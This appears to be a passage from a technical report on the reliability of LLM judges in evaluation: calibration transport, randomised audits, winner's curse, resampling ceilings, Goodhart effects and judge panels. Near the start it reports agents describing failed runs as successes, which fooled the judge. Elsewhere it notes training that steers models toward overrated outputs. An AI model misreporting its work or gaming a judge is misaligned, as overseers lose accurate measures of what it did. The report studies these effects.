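| WorkArena++ | Qwen2.5-VL | 13.8% | 14.9% |

The samples are small. The WebArena percentages are based on 78 tasks, so the judge put Qwen ahead by only two tasks. But the judge counted 6 more successes than the experts did for the GPT-4o agent, and 15 more for the Qwen agent. The judge ran on GPT-4o, so bias towards its own model can't explain the larger overcount for Qwen. The official graders, which are ordinary programs, also ranked Qwen first on both tests.

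Judges falsely accepted some runs because they relied on the agents' descriptions of their own work. In one case, the Qwen agent opened the wrong product page and described it as the right one, and the judge accepted the run. An agent that often describes its failures as successes could therefore have a higher f than one that describes its runs more accurately.

The length of the record may also matter. Ameur and colleagues quote figures from an earlier analysis of the same benchmark, which they did not rerun. The figures give the share of successful runs that each judge accepted:

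| Judge | Shortest third of records | Long or capped third |
|---|---|---|
| AER, an earlier judge design | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.48 |

When the analysis corrected each agent's success rate using error rates from the other agents, the results were off by between −0.186 and +0.097. Ameur and colleagues caution that length alone may not cause the drop, since long records could, for example, come from harder tasks.

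### Weaker models and models from the judge's own family

Some differences in a judge's error rates between systems are predictable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models, on leaderboards with 71 and 349 models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones.

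Shared mistakes explain both effects. Suppose the judge is wrong on 20 of 100 questions. A weaker model is wrong on the same 20 and on 20 others. If it gives the judge's wrong answer to 12 of the shared 20, it scores 72% instead of its true 60%. A stronger model is wrong on 10 of the judge's 20 and on no others. If it gives the judge's wrong answer to 6 of those 10, it gains 6 points, but it loses 10 on the questions that it gets right and the judge gets wrong, so it scores 86% instead of 90%. Both models give the judge's wrong answer to 60% of the questions they share as mistakes. This is about the average rate at which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer on the smaller leaderboard, against 33% expected by chance.

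The distortion is greater on yes/no questions, because two models that are both wrong always agree. With the same judge, a model that is wrong on 10 of the 20 questions the judge gets wrong scores 90%, and a better model that is wrong on only 5 scores 85%. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge fully reverses the order of a group of models on such questions if every model is right wherever the judge is right. In a more realistic test, they used Llama 3 70B to mark the ten best models on MMLU as of July 2024. The judge scrambled the ranking but did not fully reverse it. In both studies, the judge had to rely on its own knowledge of the answers, so the effect may be weaker for judges that receive an answer key.

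Kim and colleagues also found that judges could greatly overstate the accuracy of models from their own company. Models with the same developer or base architecture were more likely to share wrong answers. But accurate models tended to share wrong answers even when they came from different companies, so using a judge from another company doesn't remove the problem. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates separately for each pair of judge and model.

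Favouritism is harder to measure when judges state preferences, since a judge may prefer its own family's responses only because they are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models. No model judged its own responses. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen appeared biased by 16 points and Yi appeared unbiased, largely because Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. They then compared how different judges treated the same family's responses, which removes the effect of quality. Each family received more support from its own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, averaging 6.7. For comparison, the median gap between neighbours in the top ten of one AlpacaEval leaderboard was 1.1 points.

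The bias remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human preferences, although their two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items. Familiarity may explain part of the bias. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to the judge, per word fragment, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

Other studies disagree about how widespread and how harmful the bias is. *Play Favorites* (2025), which also controlled for quality, found that GPT and Claude judges favoured other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, judges were slightly lenient towards models in their own families, but adjusting for this did not substantially change the comparison between models. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of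 medical answers.

In the transport formula, leniency raises both s and f. If the judge in the running example accepted 93% of its own family's good outputs and 25% of the bad ones, the corrected estimate for a family member with a true pass rate of 0.70 would be about 5 points too high.

### Reusing one calibration set

Evaluators who already have human labels for one system can reuse the error rates s and f for a new system without paying for more labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tests this shortcut by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer, and the calibration labels came only from Qwen's outputs.

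On biology questions, Gemma was truly ahead by 4.8 points. The results with Mistral Large as the judge were:

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judged rates | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

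Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's good answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so the wrong model led on the raw rates. Dividing by Qwen's J of about 0.38 then made the false gap 2.6 times as large. The transport formula predicts a bias of about −0.46 for Gemma, close to the actual error of −0.52. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the shared correction again gave the wrong model a clear lead of 21.8 points.

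Calibrating Rogan–Gladen separately on each model doubled the number of human labels. It also produced an interval too wide to use, because the judge's J on Gemma's answers was near zero. PPI++ ranked the models correctly with the same number of labels as the shared correction, but it overstated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value.

Reusing one model's correction for another can mislead even when the diagnostic detects no difference between their J values. On mathematics questions, the interval for that difference included zero, and Gemma led Qwen by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with Mistral Large and 5.7 points with Gemma 4, and both intervals excluded a tie. The paper also proves that PPI++ does not avoid this problem if it reuses another model's labels, because it is unbiased only when its weight λ is 1/J, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen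 estimate.

### The four-agent benchmark

Ameur and colleagues tested the alternatives on four agents in a semi-synthetic benchmark, which combines real and simulated elements. They gave the shared correction the exact error rates for the calibration distribution, so any remaining bias came from transport. The results cover 250 repetitions:

| Method | Mean absolute error | Largest bias for any agent | Share of 95% intervals containing the true rate | Correct ranking of all four agents |
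|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared correction | 0.168 | 0.245 | 1.6% | 0 of 250 |
| Random audit, equal chances | 0.023 | Below 0.003 | 93.9% | With high probability |
| Random audit, more checks where the outcome is uncertain | 0.021 | Below 0.003 | 95.0% | With high probability |

A fourth method used the judge's exact s and f for each kind of output, which an evaluator would not normally know. Its mean absolute error was 0.018, so the random audits were nearly as accurate. The benchmark shows how badly a shared correction can fail, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. Ameur and colleagues say that tests on real agents with live judges are still needed.

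Estimating s and f for every kind of output takes many labels. In a separate simulation with 48 kinds, this approach had a mean absolute error of 0.188 with 600 calibration labels and 0.077 with 4,800. Randomly auditing 12% of the outputs under evaluation gave an error of 0.018 to 0.020. The paper does not give the number of outputs, so we can't tell which approach used fewer labels.

### How randomised auditing works

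Like PPI, a randomised audit avoids transport by taking its human labels from the system under evaluation. It has four steps:

1. The judge scores all of the system's outputs.
2. A prediction model uses the verdict and other features, such as length, to estimate the probability m that each output is good.
3. Each output goes to a human with a known probability φ, which must be above zero for every output.
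4. The evaluator averages m over all outputs, after adding (Y − m)/φ for each audited one, where Y is the human label (1 for good, 0 for bad).

Dividing by φ is called inverse-probability weighting. If an output with a one-in-ten chance of an audit is audited, it represents ten similar outputs, so its correction is multiplied by ten.

Poor predictions make the estimate noisier but do not bias it. Suppose the model rates a bad output at m = 0.9, and the audit probability is φ = 0.10. The output contributes 0.9 without an audit and 0.9 − 0.9/0.10 = −8.1 with one. The expected contribution is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−8.1) = 0, which is the correct label. If the model had rated the output at 0.3, the two contributions would be 0.3 and −2.7, and their expected value would still be zero, with less spread.

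This guarantee depends on drawing the audited outputs at random, so it doesn't hold if an evaluator audits whichever outputs look suspicious. The prediction for an output must also not use that output's own human label, which Ameur and colleagues ensure by fitting the model on separate parts of the data. The method treats human labels as correct, so it can't remove errors in them.

An audit would usually correct the ranking in the earlier example, where the judge put the better system second. Suppose each system produces 1,000 outputs and humans check a random 12% of them, about 120 per system. With predictions based only on the judge's verdicts, the 95% interval for the 10-point gap is about ± 8.8 points, and the audited estimate gives the right order about 99% of the time. The judged rates alone would give the wrong order about two-thirds of the time, and more often with larger samples.

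### What an audit costs

As with PPI++, the saving depends on ρ², the squared correlation between verdicts and human labels. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning an audit:

N/n* = 1 + (1/φ − 1)(1 − ρ²)

Here N is the number of judged outputs, φ is the share that humans check, and n* is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge. If the judge scores 2,000 outputs and ρ² = 0.70, humans need to check only 65 of them to match the precision of 200 human labels. The judge in the running example has ρ² = 0.43 at a true pass rate of 0.80, so humans would have to check about 119. Every system needs its own audit, so comparing ten systems under these conditions would take about 1,190 human labels.

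The best audit rate also depends on prices. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the rate that gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget. When the raw verdict serves as the prediction, the rate is

φ = √[(cost of a verdict / cost of a human label) × e/(v − e)]

where e is the share of verdicts that disagree with the labels and v = θ(1 − θ). If a verdict costs a hundredth of a human label, the running example at θ = 0.80 has e = 0.12 and v = 0.16, and the best rate is 17%. At θ = 0.95, e is 0.105 and v is only 0.048. The judge then makes too many mistakes to help, and the evaluator should spend the whole budget on human labels.

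Checking uncertain outputs more often usually saves only a few labels. Kim calculated savings of up to 12.9% when the judge was very accurate on one group of outputs and poor on another (ρ² of 0.8 and 0.1). With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the saving was barely 2%. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, auditing every output with equal probability gave a variance only 7.7% higher than the best possible allocation did.

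Evaluators can also use fewer labels by stopping as soon as the result looks clear, but ordinary confidence intervals do not account for repeated checking. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recomputed a 95% interval after each output, up to 3,000. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. Confidence sequences, which are intervals designed to remain valid under repeated checking, did so in 99.5%, but were wider on average at the end.

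## Theory: judge error when the score selects the output

False acceptances and false rejections partly cancel in an average. When the score decides which output to keep, the wrongly rejected outputs are discarded and the wrongly accepted ones remain. On a hard task where only 100 of 1,000 drafts are good, the judge in the running example accepts 90 of the good drafts and 180 of the 900 bad ones. It judges 81% of the drafts correctly, but two-thirds of the drafts it accepts are bad. Numerical scores have the same problem, because an output often reaches the top partly through an error in its favour.

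### The winner's curse

A measured score is a true value plus an error. The candidate with the highest score in a group is usually both good and lucky, so its score overstates its true value even if each score is unbiased on its own. This effect is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions.

Suppose K systems are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. On average, the winner's score is too high by σ × κ, where κ is the expected largest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives κ as about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. For ten, κ is 1.54, so if σ is 2 points, the winner's score is too high by about 3.1 points on average.

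If the systems differ in true quality, part of the winner's lead is real. When true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score among ten is about 4.4 points above the mean, and on average half of that lead is error.

Keeping every change that raises the measured score has a similar effect, even with one candidate. Suppose a change lowers a system's true score by 2 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2. The rule keeps this change 16% of the time, and when it does, the measured gain averages about 1 point. Hu and Tang studied this rule in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own task instructions. The final score exceeded accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. These tasks had answer keys, so the excess came from reusing a small set of questions, not from a judge.

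Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much selecting the highest scorer inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how far each new winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They rescaled the average excess to the full number of tasks and used it as a correction. The correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across the benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks, it lowered the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the correction. To check the method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score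 from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

This method corrects for luck in the choice of tasks, which matters less as a test grows. It can't detect when a judge favours one model on every task, because each new sample reuses the same verdicts. If a judge's leniency varies across ten equally good systems with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner's score is overstated by about 3 points, however many tasks the test contains.

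### Resampling until the judge accepts

Many systems draw outputs until the judge accepts one. For this use, let θ be the chance that a single draw for a given task is good. As before, the judge accepts a good output with probability θs and a bad one with probability (1 − θ)f. A rejection only postpones the result, so the chance that the returned output is good is

A = θs / [θs + (1 − θ)f]

This is the judge's precision, the share of accepted outputs that are good. For the judge in the running example, A is 0.72/0.76 = 0.95 at θ = 0.80 and 0.09/0.27 = 0.33 at θ = 0.10. The number of draws does not appear in the formula, so more sampling can't raise either figure. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) described this ceiling earlier for programs checked by incomplete software tests.

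If the system stops after N draws and returns nothing when the judge has rejected them all, the chance of returning a good output is A × [1 − (1 − p)^N], as Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proved. At θ = 0.10, the judge in the running example gives:

| Draws allowed | At least one draw is good | Returned output is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
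| 64 | 0.999 | 0.33 |

The ceiling is easy to miss with few draws. If the judge's false acceptance rate were 0.01 instead of 0.20, four draws would return a good output with probability 0.310, compared with 0.314 for a judge with the same s and no false acceptances. With unlimited draws, these probabilities would rise to 0.91 and 1.

Equivalently, selection multiplies the odds that an output is good, θ/(1 − θ), by s/f, which is 4.5 for the judge in the running example. A false rejection leads to another draw, while a false acceptance ends the search with a bad output. False rejections still matter when there is no second draw. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that filtering a coding agent's single attempt through a judge lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge discarded correct fixes.

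Real judges can have a low s/f. Iyengar analysed verdicts from eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On average, the judges accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones, an s/f of 1.8. On a task with θ = 0.50, a judge with this ratio would raise accuracy to at most 0.65.

### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

The formula applies to one task at a time, and applying it to an average pass rate overstates the ceiling. Suppose half the tasks have θ = 0.80 and half have θ = 0.10. The judge's ceilings are 0.95 and 0.33, which average 0.64. Putting the average θ of 0.45 into the formula gives 0.79.

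This probably explains much of the drop in accuracy in an experiment with random judge errors. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) took 32 answers from a small model to each of 512 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A perfect judge picked a correct answer for 77.2% of the questions. With 10% of the verdicts flipped at random (J = 0.80), the figure fell to 53.1%. It fell to 28.7% with 30% flipped and to 21.1% with 50% flipped, which is no better than choosing at random. Using the average pass rate of 0.21, the formula predicts about 71% when 10% of verdicts are flipped. The measured 53.1% is much lower, as it would be if there were many questions that the model rarely answered correctly.

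### False-positive amplification

When θ is known, the number of attempts reveals nothing more about an accepted output. An answer accepted on the tenth draw is as likely to be right as one accepted on the first. In practice θ is unknown, and a run of rejections suggests that the task is hard. In the mixture above, the chance that the accepted output is bad depends on when the judge first accepts one:

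| Draw on which the judge first accepts | Chance that the accepted output is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 4 | 61% |
| Much later | 67% |

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, call this effect false-positive amplification. If the judge first accepts an answer to a task on the Nth attempt, they estimate the task's judged pass rate as 1/N and calculate θ from that. With s = 1 and f = 0.20, their formula gives a 25% chance that the accepted answer is wrong when N = 2, 75% when N = 4, and 100% when N is 5 or more.

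The last figure is too extreme. This judge would produce one acceptance in five on a task the model can never solve, but a task the model sometimes solves could also give that result. The argument also depends on f being the same on every task. The effect is weaker if a judge is stricter on hard tasks, and Iyengar found one judge of software fixes that was more lenient on easy issues.

Human checks support the direction of the effect. Rao and colleagues had experts recheck mathematical solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts found errors in 28% of the solutions when the model had needed two attempts to get one accepted, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models that rechecked the solutions found at most about half as many errors. A developer who collects one accepted solution per problem as training data will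 therefore get the least reliable examples on the hardest problems.

The number of draws matters even more when a bad output does harm. Suppose a good output is worth 1, a bad one is worth −1, and returning nothing is worth 0. For the same mixture of tasks, the average value is 0.295 with one draw and 0.344 with two, then falls towards 0.281 as the limit on draws rises. The first two draws complete most of the easy tasks, and later draws mostly add bad outputs on hard ones.

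Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They used ordinary software tests to accept or reject solutions, then a much larger set of tests to determine which were correct. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free. Some weaker models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts.

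The weaker models' ceilings were lower, even though their wrong programs were less likely to pass the tests, because they produced many more wrong programs. In Iyengar's analysis of HumanEval, f is 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. With s = 1, if a model is right 10% of the time and has f = 0.015, 12% of its accepted programs would be wrong. If a model is right 85% of the time and has f = 0.31, 5% would be wrong.

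### The ROC curve and the limit of selection

For a judge that gives numerical scores, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots s against f at every acceptance threshold. It runs from the top right corner, where the judge accepts everything, to the origin, where it accepts nothing. If the curve rises steeply from the origin, the judge gives its highest scores almost entirely to good outputs.

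*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways to use such scores. Rejection sampling draws outputs until one clears the threshold. Best-of-N draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest score. The paper proves that, for a given task, the accuracy of both methods depends only on θ and the ROC curve.

For rejection sampling, the limit follows from the formula for A. As the threshold rises, s and f both shrink towards zero, and their ratio s/f approaches the slope of the curve at the origin. If this slope is m, accuracy approaches

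mθ / [mθ + (1 − θ)]

Best-of-N has no threshold, but it approaches the same limit as N grows, because the selected outputs have higher and higher scores. At θ = 0.10, the limit is 0.33 for a slope of 4.5, 0.69 for a slope of 20, and 0.92 for a slope of 100. If some good outputs score higher than every bad one, the limit is 1.

Measurements of s and f at one threshold constrain this slope only weakly. Suppose the judge in the running example gives numerical scores, with s = 0.90 and f = 0.20 at its usual threshold. If the curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right, its slope at the origin must be at least 4.5. On a task with θ = 0.10, the limit could then be anywhere from 0.33 to 1. Without concavity, it could be as low as 0, because the very highest scores might all go to bad outputs.

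Many judges use only a few distinct scores, so several outputs tie for first place. Iyengar proved that, with such ties, the chance that best-of-N selects a good output approaches the judge's precision at the top score as N grows. For a judge that scores from 1 to 5, the figure to measure is therefore the share of 5s that are good.

Selecting the answer with the highest score can be more or less accurate than selecting by a simple verdict. Iyengar compared the two using Weaver, which combines many weak judges into one score. On MATH-500, selecting the answer with the highest Weaver score was 86% to 93% accurate, against about 81% when selecting by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it was about 43% accurate, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict.

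### Why results with few samples do not predict the limit

When N = 2, the accuracy of best-of-N is θ² + 2θ(1 − θ) × AUC, where AUC is the area under the ROC curve, or the chance that a good draft outscores a bad one. For a judge that gives only verdicts, with ties broken at random, AUC is (1 + J)/2. Two such judges with the same J therefore do equally well with two drafts. The table compares the judge in the running example with another judge that also has J = 0.70, on a task with θ = 0.10. If a judge rejects every draft, the system returns one at random.

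| Drafts | s = 0.90, f = 0.20 | s = 0.70, f = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 0.33 | 0.99 |

J determines how much a judge shrinks the gap between two systems' averages, but it is a poor guide to how well the judge selects from many drafts. The judge of Java merges described earlier would select very well because it accepted no bad merges. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula in which the shortfall of resampling decreases linearly as J rises, but the formula also contains p, the share of outputs that the judge accepts. In this report's notation, resampling raises accuracy from θ by Jθ(1 − θ)/p, so if two judges have the same J, the one that accepts fewer outputs selects better.

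Dorner and colleagues proved more generally that, however closely someone measures best-of-N accuracy up to a given N, there are other judges whose accuracy is almost identical up to that point but then goes to 0 or to 1 as N grows. This is possible because accuracy with few samples depends largely on how the judge treats ordinary outputs, while accuracy with many samples depends on the few highest-scoring outputs, which a small trial rarely contains. If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy never falls as N grows, so a small trial gives a lower limit on later accuracy but no useful upper limit. Without concavity, it gives no lower limit either.

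With a concave curve, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples, but any advantage disappears as that number grows.

### Tests on GSM8K and MATH500

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with small Qwen3 and Llama models generating answers and a range of models from the same families judging them. The judges reasoned about each answer before scoring it from 0 to 10. In most tests, the final score was the average of five such scores.

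In the first set of tests, the researchers sampled and scored 1,000 answers to each of a few questions from GSM8K. They estimated each judge's ROC curve from these answers and used it to predict the accuracy of both methods. The predictions were close to the simulated results. On one question, several judges gave almost the same best-of-N accuracy up to N = 3 but different accuracies at larger N. Because the same 1,000 answers supplied both the curves and the simulated results, the close match is stronger evidence that the formulas are correct than that they can forecast accuracy from a small sample.

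The second set of tests covered all the test questions in GSM8K and MATH500. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B judged them, and rejection sampling was limited to 25 attempts. At the same average number of samples, rejection sampling beat best-of-N when that number was small, and best-of-N caught up as it grew. On GSM8K, the two judges did equally well with few samples, but their results differed clearly with more. The theorems cover only individual questions, but these results suggest that the pattern also holds for averages over many questions, at least for these models.

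### What the average error implies

The ROC results require detailed knowledge of the judge's errors on a given task. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived results that require only the judge's average error. They measure this error as ε², the average squared difference between the judge's score and the true value over the model's ordinary outputs for a prompt.

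Their second quantity, coverage, measures how strongly an ideal selector would have to favour outputs that the model rarely produces. The coverage coefficient, C, is the ideal selector's probability of returning an output divided by the model's probability of producing it, averaged over the outputs that the ideal selector returns. If the ideal selector returns only good outputs, in the same proportions as the model produces them, C is 1/θ, so a task with θ = 0.10 has C = 10.

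The regret of best-of-N is how far the true value of its output falls below the ideal selector's, on average. Once N is large enough relative to C, and up to a constant factor, regret is at most

R × C × log(R/ε)/N + √(Nε²)

where R is the largest possible score. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good output. The second term rises because a larger batch is also more likely to contain an output that the judge badly overrates. The N that balances them leaves a regret that grows with (Cε²)^(1/3), ignoring R and the logarithm.

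A small average error can cause a large loss when the score selects the output. Suppose a judge overrates one output in 16 by 0.4 and scores the rest exactly, so that ε² = 0.4²/16 = 0.01. Suppose the overrated outputs are truly worse than the others by slightly less than 0.4, so they get slightly higher scores. A randomly chosen output then loses only about 0.025 on average. But a batch of 16 has a 64% chance of containing at least one overrated output, and best-of-16 returns one whenever it does, for an average loss of about 0.25.

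Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N cannot avoid such cases. For any N above a small minimum, some combination of model and judge makes its regret grow roughly with √(Nε²), even when C is small. They also proved that no method can guarantee regret below about √(Cε²). Their method reaches that level by choosing at random among high-scoring outputs, with probabilities that rise with the score. Its guarantee does not get worse as N grows, but its best setting depends on C and ε, which a developer may not know.

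The bound assumes only that ε² is known for the prompt and for the model that writes the outputs. Because it is so general, it is often too weak to use. For a judge that gives verdicts, ε² is the share of wrong verdicts, which is 0.19 for the judge in the running example at θ = 0.10. The bound's second term already exceeds 1 at N = 6, while the ROC formula gives an exact limit. The theorem also leaves the constant factor unspecified, so it shows how the worst case grows with N but can't be used to certify a particular system.

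A simpler worst-case bound has no unknown constant. The returned output is one of N drafts, so the chance that it is a false acceptance is at most N times the judge's risk contribution on a single draft. With a risk contribution of 0.08, the bound is 0.32 for four drafts, and above twelve drafts it exceeds 1 and is useless. The bound holds for random and systematic errors, provided the risk contribution was measured on the same mix of tasks and outputs.

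### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies scores with no upper limit. It writes the score as V + X, where V is the true value and X is the judge's error, and looks at the average V among outputs whose score exceeds a threshold. That average depends on the tail of X, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

In a light-tailed distribution such as the normal, extreme values become rare very quickly. If V and X are independent and normal with the same spread, half of any excess in the score is real on average, so an output that scores 10 points above average is about 5 points better than average. Stricter selection therefore keeps improving quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that the average V of the selected outputs grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided that V has no upper limit, X is independent of V,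 and X's tail falls off faster than exponentially.

Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose the judge overrates one output in 1,000 by 10 points or more, while V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Only about one output in 3.5 million is truly 5 points better than average, so a score 10 points above average is almost always due to judge error. If X is heavy-tailed and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average V among the selected outputs falls back to the average of all outputs, and selecting by score is no better than choosing at random. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It also proves related results for reinforcement learning, where training can steer a model toward outputs the judge overrates.

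Both selection theorems assume that the error is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to be false in practice. They note that a bounded score rules out the catastrophic case, but this doesn't make selection safe. The judge in the running example gives only scores of 0 or 1, and it still returns a bad output two-thirds of the time at θ = 0.10.

Kwa and colleagues examined two small reward models, which are trained to score responses for reinforcement learning, to see which kind of tail real judges have. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama model looked roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random text were harder to classify but still consistent with a light tail. The test measured the scores rather than the errors because the true values were unknown. A sample of 16,000 responses is also too small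 to reveal an error that occurs once in a million outputs, which a search over millions of outputs would probably find.

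## Theory: several judges in sequence or in a panel

A single judge's mistakes carry directly into the decision, so developers often add more judges. In a sequence, each judge assesses what the earlier stages passed on. In a panel, several judges assess the same output, and a rule such as a majority vote combines their verdicts. The accuracy of the final decision depends on how often each judge errs and how often the judges err on the same outputs.

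### At least one error in a sequence

Suppose a sequence has k stages, and each stage errs on a share e of the inputs. If the errors are independent, an input gets through every stage without an error with probability (1 − e)ᵏ. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

Whatever the dependence, this chance can't exceed ke, because k groups of inputs that each make up a share e can't cover more than ke in total. This limit is called the union bound. The chance also can't fall below e, since one stage alone errs that often. Five stages with an error rate of 5% give:

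| How the stages' errors overlap | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| Never on the same input | 25% |
| Independently | 22.6% |
| Always on the same inputs | 5% |

From the error rates alone, we can therefore conclude that the chance of at least one error is between 5% and 25%. If the rates differ between stages, the lower limit is the largest rate and the upper limit is their sum, capped at 100%. Assuming independence is fairly cautious here, because the worst case is only 2.4 points higher than the chance under independence.

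### When a later stage repairs an error

These formulas count inputs on which some stage errs, but the final result can still be right if a later stage reverses the mistake. Suppose an output must pass two judges like the one in the running example, with s = 0.90 and f = 0.20. The second judge can catch a bad output that the first accepted, but it never sees a good output that the first rejected. If the errors are random and independent, the two judges together accept 0.90² = 81% of good outputs and 0.20² = 4% of bad ones. For 1,000 outputs, 600 of them good, the results are:

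| Rule | Good outputs rejected | Bad outputs accepted | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Two judges, both must accept | 114 | 16 | 130 |
| Three judges, all must accept | 163 | 3 | 166 |
| Two judges, one acceptance is enough | 6 | 144 | 150 |

If both judges saw all 1,000 outputs, at least one would err on 258, but requiring both to accept gives a wrong result on only 130. Adding a third judge removes almost all the remaining false acceptances but increases the total number of wrong results. If the judges always made the same mistakes, every row would show 140.

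A later stage can't repair an error in something it doesn't check. If one judge checks a medical summary for factual accuracy and the next checks its tone, a factual error the first judge misses will remain.

A later stage is more likely to correct an earlier stage's error when it has evidence that the earlier one lacked. *JuryProbe* (2026) deals with panels that check facts without reference material and can all miss the same false claim. It sends accepted claims with a high risk of shared error to a stage that checks them against evidence. That stage can't catch a false claim that the system classed as low-risk and never sent on.

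### Majority votes

A majority of three judges is wrong when at least two of them err. If the judges err independently, this happens with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³

If three judges each err with probability e = 0.10 and their errors are independent, the majority errs 2.8% of the time. If the judges always err together, the majority errs 10% of the time, the same as a single judge.

The worst case is 15%. Over 100 outputs, three judges with a 10% error rate make 30 errors between them. Each wrong majority uses up at least two of those errors, so there can be at most 15 wrong majorities. The judges reach this limit if their errors fall as follows:

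| Number of outputs | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 5 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 85 | Right | Right | Right | Right |

*Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (Bax, 2021) gives this example and proves the general limit. For an odd number m of voters with an average error rate e below one half, the majority is wrong at most 2e × [1 − 1/(m + 1)] of the time. The majority vote of nine judges with an average error rate of 10% could therefore be wrong 18% of the time, and for a panel of any size the majority's error rate is never more than twice the average.

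Dependence between judges' errors can also help. If the three judges never erred on the same output, the majority would always be right. In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues listed all 28 ways in which three classifiers could each be right on 6 of 10 objects. The majority's accuracy ranged from 40% to 90%. It was above the 64.8% expected from independent classifiers in 12 cases and below the 60% accuracy of each classifier alone in 5.

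The rate at which each pair of judges errs together isn't enough to determine how often the majority is wrong. In the 15% example, every pair errs together on 5 outputs in 100. The same would be true if all three judges erred on one set of 5 outputs and each erred alone on 5 others, but then the majority would be wrong only 5% of the time. The correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, is 0.44 in both cases.

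### The MedJUDGE analysis

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) applies such formulas to medicine. MedJUDGE is a proposed set of requirements for judges in healthcare. In the paper's main example, three GPT-4 judges check a hospital discharge summary in turn for factual accuracy, medication safety and clarity. If each judge has an error rate of 15%, the chance of at least one error is 39%, and with five judges it would be 56%.

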